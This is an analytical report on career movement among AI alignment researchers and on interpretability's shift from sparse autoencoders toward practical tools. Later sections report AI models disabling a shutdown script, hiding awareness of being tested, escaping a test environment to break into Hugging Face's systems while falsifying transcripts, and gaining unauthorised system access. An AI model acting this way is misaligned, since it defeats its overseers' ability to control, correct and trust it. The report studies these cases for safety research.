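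The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned a review of an earlier version. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the anonymous evaluator suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers move. That choice matters a lot for alignment because papers on interpretability and AI control mostly cite the same machine learning conferences, so a move between those subfields would barely register. Agent foundations draws more on mathematics and decision theory, so the penalty is probably more informative about moves into that subfield.

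### Moving at the start of a career

Moving might be easier for newcomers, who have less expertise and reputation to leave behind. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The team measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the text of published abstracts.

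An average-sized change of subject lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.0 percent. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grades, on a four-point scale, would have had about the same effect. Among those who enrolled, people who had changed subject took longer to graduate, with a rate of graduating 10.7 percent lower at any given time. They had about as many papers and citations as other students, and were no more likely to be among the most successful.

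Here too, the people who switched subjects were different beforehand. Their undergraduate grades averaged about 3.53, against 3.61 for applicants who stayed in their subject. They were 1.05 percentage points less likely to get in than others applying to the same programme in the same year, and adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and similar factors reduced this gap to 0.80. The recorded differences therefore explain roughly a quarter of the gap, though the adjusted comparison left out many applicants with incomplete records. Among enrolled students, selection may have hidden some of the disadvantage of switching. If admissions committees demanded more of switchers, those who got in were probably unusually able, and their papers would look better than a typical switcher's.

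This disadvantage seems modest next to the pivot penalty, but Hill and colleagues found that penalty at every career stage. Doctoral students may do better because they have years to learn a subject before their main papers come out, while an alignment fellow who is expected to publish within a few months doesn't have that time.

Xiang and colleagues also found that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject reduced the admissions penalty by about three quarters. This reduction could be due to chance on their main measure of distance, but it was clearer on two others. If the same holds in alignment, a good reference from an interpretability mentor would lose some of its value in other subfields, and a newcomer who wanted to move would benefit from first working with someone in the new subfield.

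### What makes people move

After the Soviet Union collapsed, a few hundred of its mathematicians settled in the United States. They had specialised in different fields from the Americans, so some American fields suddenly received many newcomers and others almost none. Borjas and Doran (2015) used this natural experiment in *Cognitive Mobility* and found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received the most. They attribute this to diminishing returns, and Kitcher's model predicts much the same for people competing for a limited prize.

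Selection is less of a worry here because the émigrés had chosen their specialities long before, in another country, so they weren't drawn to American fields that were already in decline. But the Americans who changed fields were presumably those who had another field they could work in. In an earlier paper on the same events, Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' became less productive, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. Crowding therefore pushed some mathematicians into other fields and others out of research.

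The pressure to move may be weaker in alignment. American mathematics departments had a fairly fixed number of posts, whereas interpretability has grown because companies and funders kept adding places. While that continues, a newcomer can join a crowded subfield without displacing anyone. Competition for fellowships is fiercer, but it affects people choosing a first subfield more than people thinking of leaving one.

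To move, researchers also need to be able to enter another subfield. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died, using 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in their last five years, they used an algorithm to collect other papers on similar subjects, and treated each collection as a subfield. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

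After a scientist died, papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Within five years the rise had made up for the fall. The number of new papers that reached the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though many were experienced scientists. They took up its central topics but drew mainly on research from outside it.

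A death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with how promising a subfield is, so this is good evidence that the leading scientist's presence had kept people away. It is weaker evidence about how well outsiders do in general, because the people who entered may have been those with the best ideas. Azoulay and colleagues counted arrivals but not departures, and some of the new arrivals may have continued their old work.

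The scientists themselves rarely controlled who could enter their subfields. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the death of a scientist with more citations than the group's median, and by 4 percent after the other deaths. Among the more cited scientists' subfields, those with less closely related papers also gained more outsiders, but that difference could be due to chance.

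Small theoretical subfields of alignment may deter experienced researchers in a similar way if a few people have set the questions and vocabulary. That could be a loss for the subfield as well as the researcher, since someone arriving from interpretability would probably know methods and papers that existing members don't.

### What the alumni surveys cover

Fellowship programmes are well placed to follow people's careers, and MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024. Seventy-two replied, or 46 percent. Of these, 78 percent were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 1.4 percent were working to make AI more capable. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It had trained more than 450 people by then, so at most about a quarter replied.

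Both surveys show that respondents mostly stayed in alignment, but neither survey's results compare the subfield people worked on as fellows with the one they work on now. MATS reports that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That figure also counts a former fellow who stayed with sparse autoencoders the same as one who moved to AI control. A follow-up of MATS's 2024 extension found that 75 percent of fellows had published results in some form, but this doesn't show whether they changed subfields either.

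The surveys are also opt-in, and MATS warns that respondents to the 2025 survey were disproportionately engaged and successful. Someone who tried another subfield, failed and left alignment is probably among the least likely to reply. Even a survey that asked about moves could therefore make switching look safer than it is.

In some of the free-text answers from 2024, people described their plans. Interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those continuing with research. One respondent wanted to work out how to break neural networks into parts so that interpretability could make real progress, and expected this eventually to make proper research on agent foundations possible. Under that plan, the researcher could work toward the harder problem without leaving interpretability. Another had about ten ideas and would start with "the quicker, tractable ones". A third was considering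 AI governance because it lacked people with technical knowledge. MATS chose which answers to publish, so the answers show that some people have such plans, but not how many do or how many carry them out.

In 2025, respondents also named what had helped them most. The most common single answer was increased research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which makes sense if one adds up the last three. The difference matters for the training argument because a connection or reference is often tied to a particular subfield, while a skill need not be.

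### Leaving mechanistic interpretability

Daniel Tan joined the training phase of Nanda's stream at MATS and worked on circuits built from sparse autoencoders, then spent months on related projects. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, written in late 2024, explains Tan's decision to leave. Tan had looked for the circuits that make a small model refuse harmful requests and found little of interest. Researchers in the field couldn't agree on what they were looking for inside models, and Tan cared more about what models believe and want than about the mathematics of their components. Tan also blamed a lack of good mentoring and collaborators, and mediocre research taste.

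Tan felt conflicted about leaving because interpretability was becoming more popular at the time. Tan also described a "bubble" in which researchers drift towards questions that mainly interest each other. If such bubbles are common, they make leaving harder, because few people outside the subfield can judge an applicant's work.

Tan doubted that the work had taught much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. It had instead taught how to avoid fooling oneself, how to improvise, and how to quickly produce a graph that answers the question. These habits are useful in any experimental subfield, but they are harder to show an employer than experience with a particular tool.

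The move went well. In January 2025 Tan returned to MATS to work with Owain Evans, who mostly studies how models behave rather than what happens inside them. In February, Evans's group published *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), with Tan as second author. It showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and it became one of the year's best-known alignment papers. But someone who had failed to find a good place would have been less likely to announce the move.

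Tan moved from one experimental subfield to another, as did Nanda's former fellow Cody Rushing. Interpretability probably prepares people fairly well for such moves, because they already know how to run experiments on models and write up the results. Many can also train probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input), which AI control researchers can use to watch for signs of deception. Those who move may still have to learn to train large models or build realistic tests.

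Much less of what researchers learn in interpretability carries over to agent foundations, where they mostly work with definitions and proofs. If Wentworth is right that the hard problems take years of technical study, working in interpretability first could delay that study.

Whole teams can also change direction without leaving their subfield. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind adopted more practical aims. Such a change could improve the portfolio considerably, but it would not be included in a count of moves between subfields.

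### How to measure movement

The counts of papers and staff described earlier don't track individuals either. A more useful dataset would list each researcher's safety papers in order and record the subfield of the first, third and fifth. Comparing people who started in interpretability with people who started in evaluations, alignment training or agent foundations would show whether people stay longer in some subfields than in others, and where they go when they leave.

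Measuring how switching changes the balance between subfields requires counting moves in both directions. In the invented field with 80 people on the tractable problem and 20 on the hard one, if eight people left each problem for the other, 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would have moved, but the split would still be 80 to 20.

How much these moves rebalance the field also depends on how fast it grows. Suppose 80 percent of newcomers start on the tractable problem, and a quarter of those move to the hard one after three years. If the field has taken in the same number of people every year for ten years, the tractable problem's share falls from 80 to 66 percent. If the intake has doubled every year for a long time, only one person in eight has been there for three years, and the share falls to 77.5 percent. Alignment is probably closer to the second case, since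 most of the conference papers in the tracker are recent. Even if many researchers eventually move, the field could stay lopsided for as long as it keeps growing quickly.

Several details could make the comparison misleading. Most people who write one safety paper may never write a fifth, so those who stop should be counted separately. A middle author on a large paper may have contributed a single experiment without changing subfield, so it would be safer to count only papers on which the person is a main author. Nobody could start in AI control before the subfield existed, so people should be compared with others who entered in the same year. Whether someone counts as having left also depends on how their new work is labelled. Tan called the new work "prosaic interpretability", which would mean Tan stayed in the subfield, but one commenter thought it was hardly interpretability at all.

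A harder problem is that people who start in interpretability may already differ from other researchers before their first project. MATS could address this using its rankings of applicants. Applicants who just missed a place in an interpretability stream and joined another stream should be quite similar to those who just got in. If the two groups were working on different things three years later, the subfield they started in would be the likely reason. Each stream takes only a handful of fellows, so MATS would have to combine many streams and several cohorts. But it already has the rankings and would mainly need to find out what its alumni work on now.

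## Interpretability as a test case

Career data can show whether people leave a subfield, but people can also change what they work on without leaving. Interpretability has the most papers of any safety subfield, and two of its best-known teams announced new priorities in December 2025 and December 2026. If researchers in a large, accessible subfield can notice and correct their mistakes, interpretability should show signs of it.

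### How interpretability became easy to enter

Chris Olah, working first at Google and then at OpenAI, made one of the first systematic attempts to explain neural networks part by part. The smallest parts are neurons, each of which outputs a single number. In image models, researchers found neurons that responded to curves, wheels or cars, and traced some of the connections between them. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) describes a car neuron that combines signals from active wheel neurons below the car with other visual signals. Researchers call a connected group like this a circuit.

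Nanda later took a network trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, and worked out how it got its answers. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles and to combine them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Angles wrap around, so the method suits the problem, but Nanda did not expect to find it. He told 80,000 Hours that results like this made him think researchers might come to understand everything important that happens inside a model.

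A beginner could repeat such work on modest hardware. Nanda also wrote TransformerLens, a free software library for recording and changing a model's activations. With McDougall's tutorials and Nanda's list of 200 problems, newcomers had tools, exercises and a choice of projects before they met anyone in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contains a more recent list of problems.

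Employers encouraged them too. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was an ideal time to join the field and that much of the work didn't need huge computing resources. He particularly invited neuroscientists, since data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. Nanda estimated that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to a couple of hundred by July 2025.

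### What sparse autoencoders were for

Language models turned out to be messier than image models. Most of their neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. The activations of 10,000 neurons can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Only 10,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but vastly more can be nearly so. A model can therefore represent millions of concepts, each with its own direction, with a little interference between them.

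A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses *f* to build a copy of *x*, written *x̂*. In a common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each entry, or "feature", would then stand for one concept that a person could recognise.

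Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. When it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be only about 3 percent. The gap matters because the most ambitious hope was to understand a model completely enough to rule out hidden deception.

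Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with fewer active features. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little from the first half of that year. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say how accurate they needed to be before they were useful.

The team learned more once it tested the method on practical tasks. One task was to detect harmful requests from the model's activations when the user had added a jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to comply. The detector had to work even on kinds of jailbreak it hadn't been trained on. Sparse autoencoders mostly didn't cope well with these new jailbreaks, and a simple probe trained directly on the activations did better. The researchers had expected the autoencoders to do well because their features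 should correspond to clean concepts. The probe worked because a jailbroken model still represented the request as harmful, even though it no longer refused it.

In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. It still considered them a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. The team had worked on the method and could have kept publishing about it.

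### Two verdicts in the spring of 2025

Amodei published his essay the following month. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

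Nanda had some evidence that the tools could help. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and had several teams try to discover it. Nanda says most of the teams succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. This is encouraging, but with so few teams, the winning team may simply have had better researchers.

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They reviewed a decade of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for instance, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led to a model's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language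 model BERT that seemed to represent one clear idea, until they tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers took months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also gave a reason to expect this pattern to continue. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. An explanation a billion times shorter has to leave out most of the unusual cases, where safety failures often occur. They compared reverse engineering a model to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule of air.

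This is a strong argument against trying to understand a whole model, but a much weaker one against trying to answer a particular question about it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents its situation as a test needs only that one fact, and can ignore most of those terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, because they recommended representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a model's behaviour. The probes and steering vectors that beat sparse autoencoders work in much the same way. Hendrycks was recommending a method he had helped develop, but the DeepMind results support him on this point.

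The two essays therefore disagreed more about how completely anyone could understand models than about whether to look inside them. Conference counts of interpretability papers can include both approaches. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, many people in the subfield were using the wrong methods, but that doesn't mean most of them should have left.

Amodei's timetable also weakens his case for the most ambitious work. If powerful AI could arrive within two years and a reliable scan would take five to ten, the scan would probably come too late unless interpretability research sped up or governments gave researchers more time. He wanted both. A researcher who expected neither would have reason to prefer tools that could be ready sooner, even if they revealed much less.

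### The turn to practical problems

Nanda had made that choice by July 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well", and he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He didn't expect any other method to guarantee it either. He now saw interpretability as having a large chance of a moderate benefit, rather than a small chance of an enormous one.

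In December 2025, he and seven colleagues set out their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A project begins with a goal that matters for advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that would show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. They can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they check whether the exploration has produced anything useful.

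They completed one of their own investigations without using the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting where it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after the researchers had asked it not to. Although this looked like self-preservation, the model's written reasoning seemed confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

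The team acknowledges that measurable tasks have their own danger. A lie detector that only catches a model openly planning to lie would get an excellent score and miss more careful deception. Alzheimer's researchers had a similar problem when they measured plaques instead of memory. One commenter worried that future systems will know more about how people test them, so methods that work on today's models may stop working. The commenter would rather build artificial cases with the expected features of future systems, while Nanda generally prefers real models because artificial ones can have odd features of their own.

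Another commenter thought that asking how each project will help with advanced AI could prevent important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted where their discoveries would lead. A second researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. In the dispute with Wentworth, Gao had also argued that nobody can tell in advance what will matter, but Gao was defending popular work, whereas the commenter was defending the ambitious research that Nanda's team was leaving.

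The new approach also makes the first steps in interpretability a less reliable guide to later work. Nanda and his colleagues leave toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 Small off their list of promising areas, because findings from them may not apply to advanced systems. Nanda's own exercise for beginners uses GPT-2 Small. The model may still be good for practice, but a newcomer who picks research questions by extending such exercises could end up on work that the subfield's leaders no longer recommend.

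Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs than with the failure of old methods. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need to read activations to learn what they can now learn from text. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems and tried to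 cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

### A defence of the ambitious version

Some researchers still hope to understand whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and used to believe in superposition too.

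Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, and a famous neuron elsewhere in the model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. After changes to the design, but not to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He thinks people can now understand most neurons in language models too, including very large ones.

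If he is right, sparse autoencoders were partly an attempt to solve a problem that didn't exist, and hundreds of papers rested on the same mistake. Leaders who lowered their ambitions in 2025 may also have done so too early, much as mathematicians left the study of foliations because they believed little remained to do.

However, the evidence is much stronger for image models than for language models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the figures for language models come from what Goodfire calls preliminary audits, and that its one example from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked part. Interpretable neurons also don't make the whole model interpretable, since someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know why the model broke a rule.

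*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether plain neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. These results suggest that neurons are an alternative to more complicated tools and need fewer resources, which is good news for both ambitious and practical researchers, but they don't show that complete understanding is within reach.

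### What interpretability has done for released models

The best-known contribution concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in September 2025, Anthropic put it in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful behaviour. Henry recounts that it never behaved harmfully, but that it said it suspected a test in more than 80 of the scenarios.

Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on contrasting statements, such as one presenting a scenario as fictional and another presenting it as real. The differences gave them directions associated with awareness of being tested, and they steered the model away from these. The model then mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases with some directions, though the rate was between 0 and 5 percent in most settings. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

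The highest figure probably overstates the problem. If a setting covered 100 scenarios once each and the true rate were 5 percent, chance alone would produce eight or more failures about one time in eight, and the researchers tried several settings. Even 9 percent is slightly below the previous model's rate of roughly 11 percent. The work showed that a perfect score was misleading, but not that the new model was worse than the old one. Anthropic released the new model, and interpretability seems to have affected how much people could trust the test more than it affected the decision to release.

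The method was also very simple. Nanda notes that subtracting activations from a single pair of prompts was enough, and that years of ambitious reverse engineering contributed basically nothing to it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than these simple directions. A beginner who has completed the happiness exercise already knows most of the technique, which supports the claim that easy projects can teach useful skills. But the work required access to Anthropic's unreleased model, which few newcomers have.

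*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy will rebuild the activation badly. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

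The training doesn't force the descriptions to be true, so the team checked its findings by other means. It also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and AI agents with the method investigated the model better than agents without it. The team has released its code and some trained examples for popular open models. This will help others test the method, but it also gives newcomers another easy source of projects, which could lead to a new run of minor papers.

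Sparse autoencoders contributed to the same audit. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as valuable for studying behaviour that matters for safety, but awkward to use, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of active features, many of them only about grammar. Fellows in Anthropic's programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with these features and 95 percent with ordinary ones.

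Probes may have the most direct effect on people who use AI. They take so little compute to run that a developer can check every conversation, and Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that they had helped add misuse-detection probes to public versions of Gemini. Nanda cautioned in 2025 that nobody yet had much experience with attackers trying to evade probes.

Investigators of the most serious incident of 2026 had to work without interpretability. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts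 it evaluated. Henry searched METR's report and OpenAI's own, and neither contains the word "interpretability".

Henry concludes from the incident that reading models' internals is necessary, since agents can falsify what they write. That is reasonable, but OpenAI also found that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. At least in this case, the easiest improvement was to turn that monitor on.

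Anthropic also started with text when it investigated incidents involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. To look for more cases, the company searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the search. Lindsey counts the investigation among the interpretability team's recent work. Reading a model's internals may help explain why it acted as it did, but someone usually has to find the incident first.

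### Correction or a new justification

This history can be read as a success. Nanda's team tested a popular method against simpler ones, published the disappointing results and moved on, about a year and a half after the method first attracted wide attention. Critics of amyloid research complained for decades without seeing a comparable change. Interpretability researchers could correct themselves faster because their tests take days rather than years, so the quick feedback that attracted people to the field may also have helped them find their mistake.

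A sceptic could reply that the researchers stayed in interpretability and only found better reasons for what they were already doing. Nanda and his colleagues advise researchers to choose important problems that suit interpretability researchers' skills. An interpretability researcher who follows that advice will seldom have reason to leave the field. One long-standing critic, commenting on the new approach, blamed the community for admiring a few leading figures too much and thought the previous approach's failure had been entirely foreseeable, which would mean the correction came years late.

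But the advice isn't just an excuse. People who move to unfamiliar work often do worse at first, so it can be right to look for a better use of existing skills. The sceptic's account also doesn't fit the shutdown investigation, in which interpretability researchers didn't use their specialised tools because reading the transcript was enough. DeepMind's team seems to have changed its methods as well as its aims, but it kept its people and probably its budget.

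| What to check | If the subfield corrected itself | If mainly the justification changed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on sparse autoencoders | They decline, except where the method does well | They continue, with new reasons in the introduction | Anthropic still develops the method, mostly for discovery, where it does well |
| Response when a simpler method works | Researchers use it and stop | They look for another task for the old method | DeepMind stopped after reading Gemini's reasoning |
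| New recruits and money | They shift towards more neglected subfields | They keep arriving as before | MATS has decided to reduce interpretability's share, but investors and AI companies remain interested |
| Effect on decisions | Developers change a model or delay a release | Case studies accompany releases that would have happened anyway | Better audits and some probes in use, but no clear case of a delayed release |

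The evidence on methods favours correction, but the evidence on money favours it less. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying the company or forming a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Commercial money may never have been available to agent foundations or AI control, so its arrival in interpretability needn't mean that those subfields lost anything. It would be stronger evidence of distortion if safety funders and fellowship programmes kept adding interpretability places after the subfield's leaders had said that other subfields needed people more.

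The people who stayed might still reduce the imbalance if they now do different work. If 5 percent of the 657 interpretability papers in the conference tracker had been about monitoring untrustworthy models, that would have been 33 papers, more than three times the tracker's nine on AI control. Such papers might still be labeled "interpretability", so someone could check for this shift by sorting the papers of 2026 and 2027 by the problem they address instead of the method they use. The count should separate newcomers from established researchers, because the subfield's leaders have secure jobs and can more easily abandon a method, while a newcomer with a half-finished paper on sparse autoencoders has a strong reason to complete it.

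Anthropic's goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 also provides a test. Nanda doubts that any method will reliably detect deception. If the goal is clearly missed, a self-correcting subfield should lose some of its new places to other approaches. The sceptic will have a much better case if the number of places keeps rising and only the goal changes.

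## Ways to correct an unbalanced intake

Fellowship programmes can change the mix of newcomers without waiting for established researchers to switch subfields, because they decide which mentors to support and how many fellows each mentor gets. MATS has been trying to reduce interpretability's share since 2024, and its publications show where it ran into difficulty.

### How MATS chooses mentors

In winter 2023–24, MATS took 63 fellows from 429 applicants. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 percent of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, including 37 percent that featured mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability filled the first day of the two-day symposium. The field had only about 500 technical researchers at the time, and MATS's staff worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally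 steer" the field. They planned to have fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors and more mentors in evaluations, scalable oversight, control and governance.

MATS could redirect people who were already entering the field as well as bring in others. When it asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24 percent said alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent said the same research with one, and 21 percent said they would have worked at a technology company on something else.

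But MATS could only choose among willing mentors. Ryan Kidd, then its co-executive director, commented on the retrospective that MATS had approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023 and found one who was interested. For the following summer and winter, it approached 25 and heard back from seven more. Interpretability had no such shortage. In summer 2024, MATS still listed 15 interpretability mentors, compared with nine for oversight and control and eight for evaluations.

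By the next winter, MATS had more mentors to choose from. According to its post on mentor selection, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the programme expected to accept 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from AI companies' safety teams, research non-profits, policy think tanks and funders rated the applicants, mostly in areas they knew. MATS generally accepted people with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some with ratings between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its advisers were biased. For some neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisers who specialised in them.

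MATS accepted a smaller proportion of applicants in interpretability than in evaluations, oversight and control. Yet interpretability had a somewhat larger share of the fellow places than of the mentors. MATS gave more places to highly rated mentors, and for returning mentors it also counted ratings from past fellows. This probably favours an established subfield, where more mentors have a record. Nanda, for example, had taken ten of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. A programme that wants to change the mix of newcomers therefore needs a target for fellows as well as for mentors.

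Competition among mentors has since become much fiercer. In February 2026, Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that 275 people had applied to mentor that summer and MATS had to reject about 80 percent of them. Thirty advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth automatically and rejected the bottom two fifths. About half of the successful mentors came from the group in between. When choosing from that group, MATS considered how past fellows and staff had rated returning mentors, and accepted some new mentors because they worked on agendas it thought deserved a boost. Its staff can therefore do a lot to correct an imbalance if they want to.

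| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Fellows | What MATS published about interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Not given | 20–23 | 63 | 52% of presentations |
| Summer 2024 | 60 | About 40 | About 90 | 15 mentors |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | Not given | 80 expected | Larger share of fellows than of mentors |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | No share in its summary |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | 100 planned | 120 planned | Part of the empirical track |

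The figures for the summer 2024, 2025 and 2026 cohorts come from MATS's pages about them. The 100 mentors planned for 2026 are more than Kidd's rejection rate implies, perhaps because some applications covered several mentors. The last column is less informative for later cohorts because the published figures don't divide the empirical track into subfields, so they don't show whether interpretability's share of fellows has fallen since 2024. MATS could settle this by publishing the number of fellows in each subfield.

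The programme has also shifted from theoretical mentors and agendas to empirical ones, according to Kidd, who described the change in late 2025 in the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had complained that the typical MATS fellow was getting worse, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, and argued that Habryka was noticing this shift. He thought it was good that fellows now spent more of their time on experiments than on reading about strategy.

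This shift helps with one imbalance and may worsen another. By Kidd's count, 44 percent of the fellows in winter 2023–24 worked on interpretability, 17 percent on oversight or control, and 8 percent on agent foundations. If fellows have since moved from interpretability to control, that should please anyone who thought control was neglected, but Wentworth and Soares might object that one set of accessible problems has replaced another.

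MATS still supports theory. Its streams for summer 2026 included one in agent foundations and one at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. If a tenth of the 120 fellows joined agent foundations, the subfield would gain 12 people, more than the eight it had in total on the 2025 staff list, and interpretability would be only slightly smaller without them.

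### When the planners are wrong

Correcting the intake helps only if the people doing it can tell which work is more important. Suppose nobody is sure which of the two problems in the invented field of 100 researchers is worth twice as much as the other. An even split yields total progress of 21.2 either way. Putting 80 people on the more valuable problem raises this to 22.4, but putting them on the wrong one lowers it to 17.9. Since a right choice gains 1.2 and a wrong one loses 3.3, a planner has to be right about three times in four to do better than the even split.

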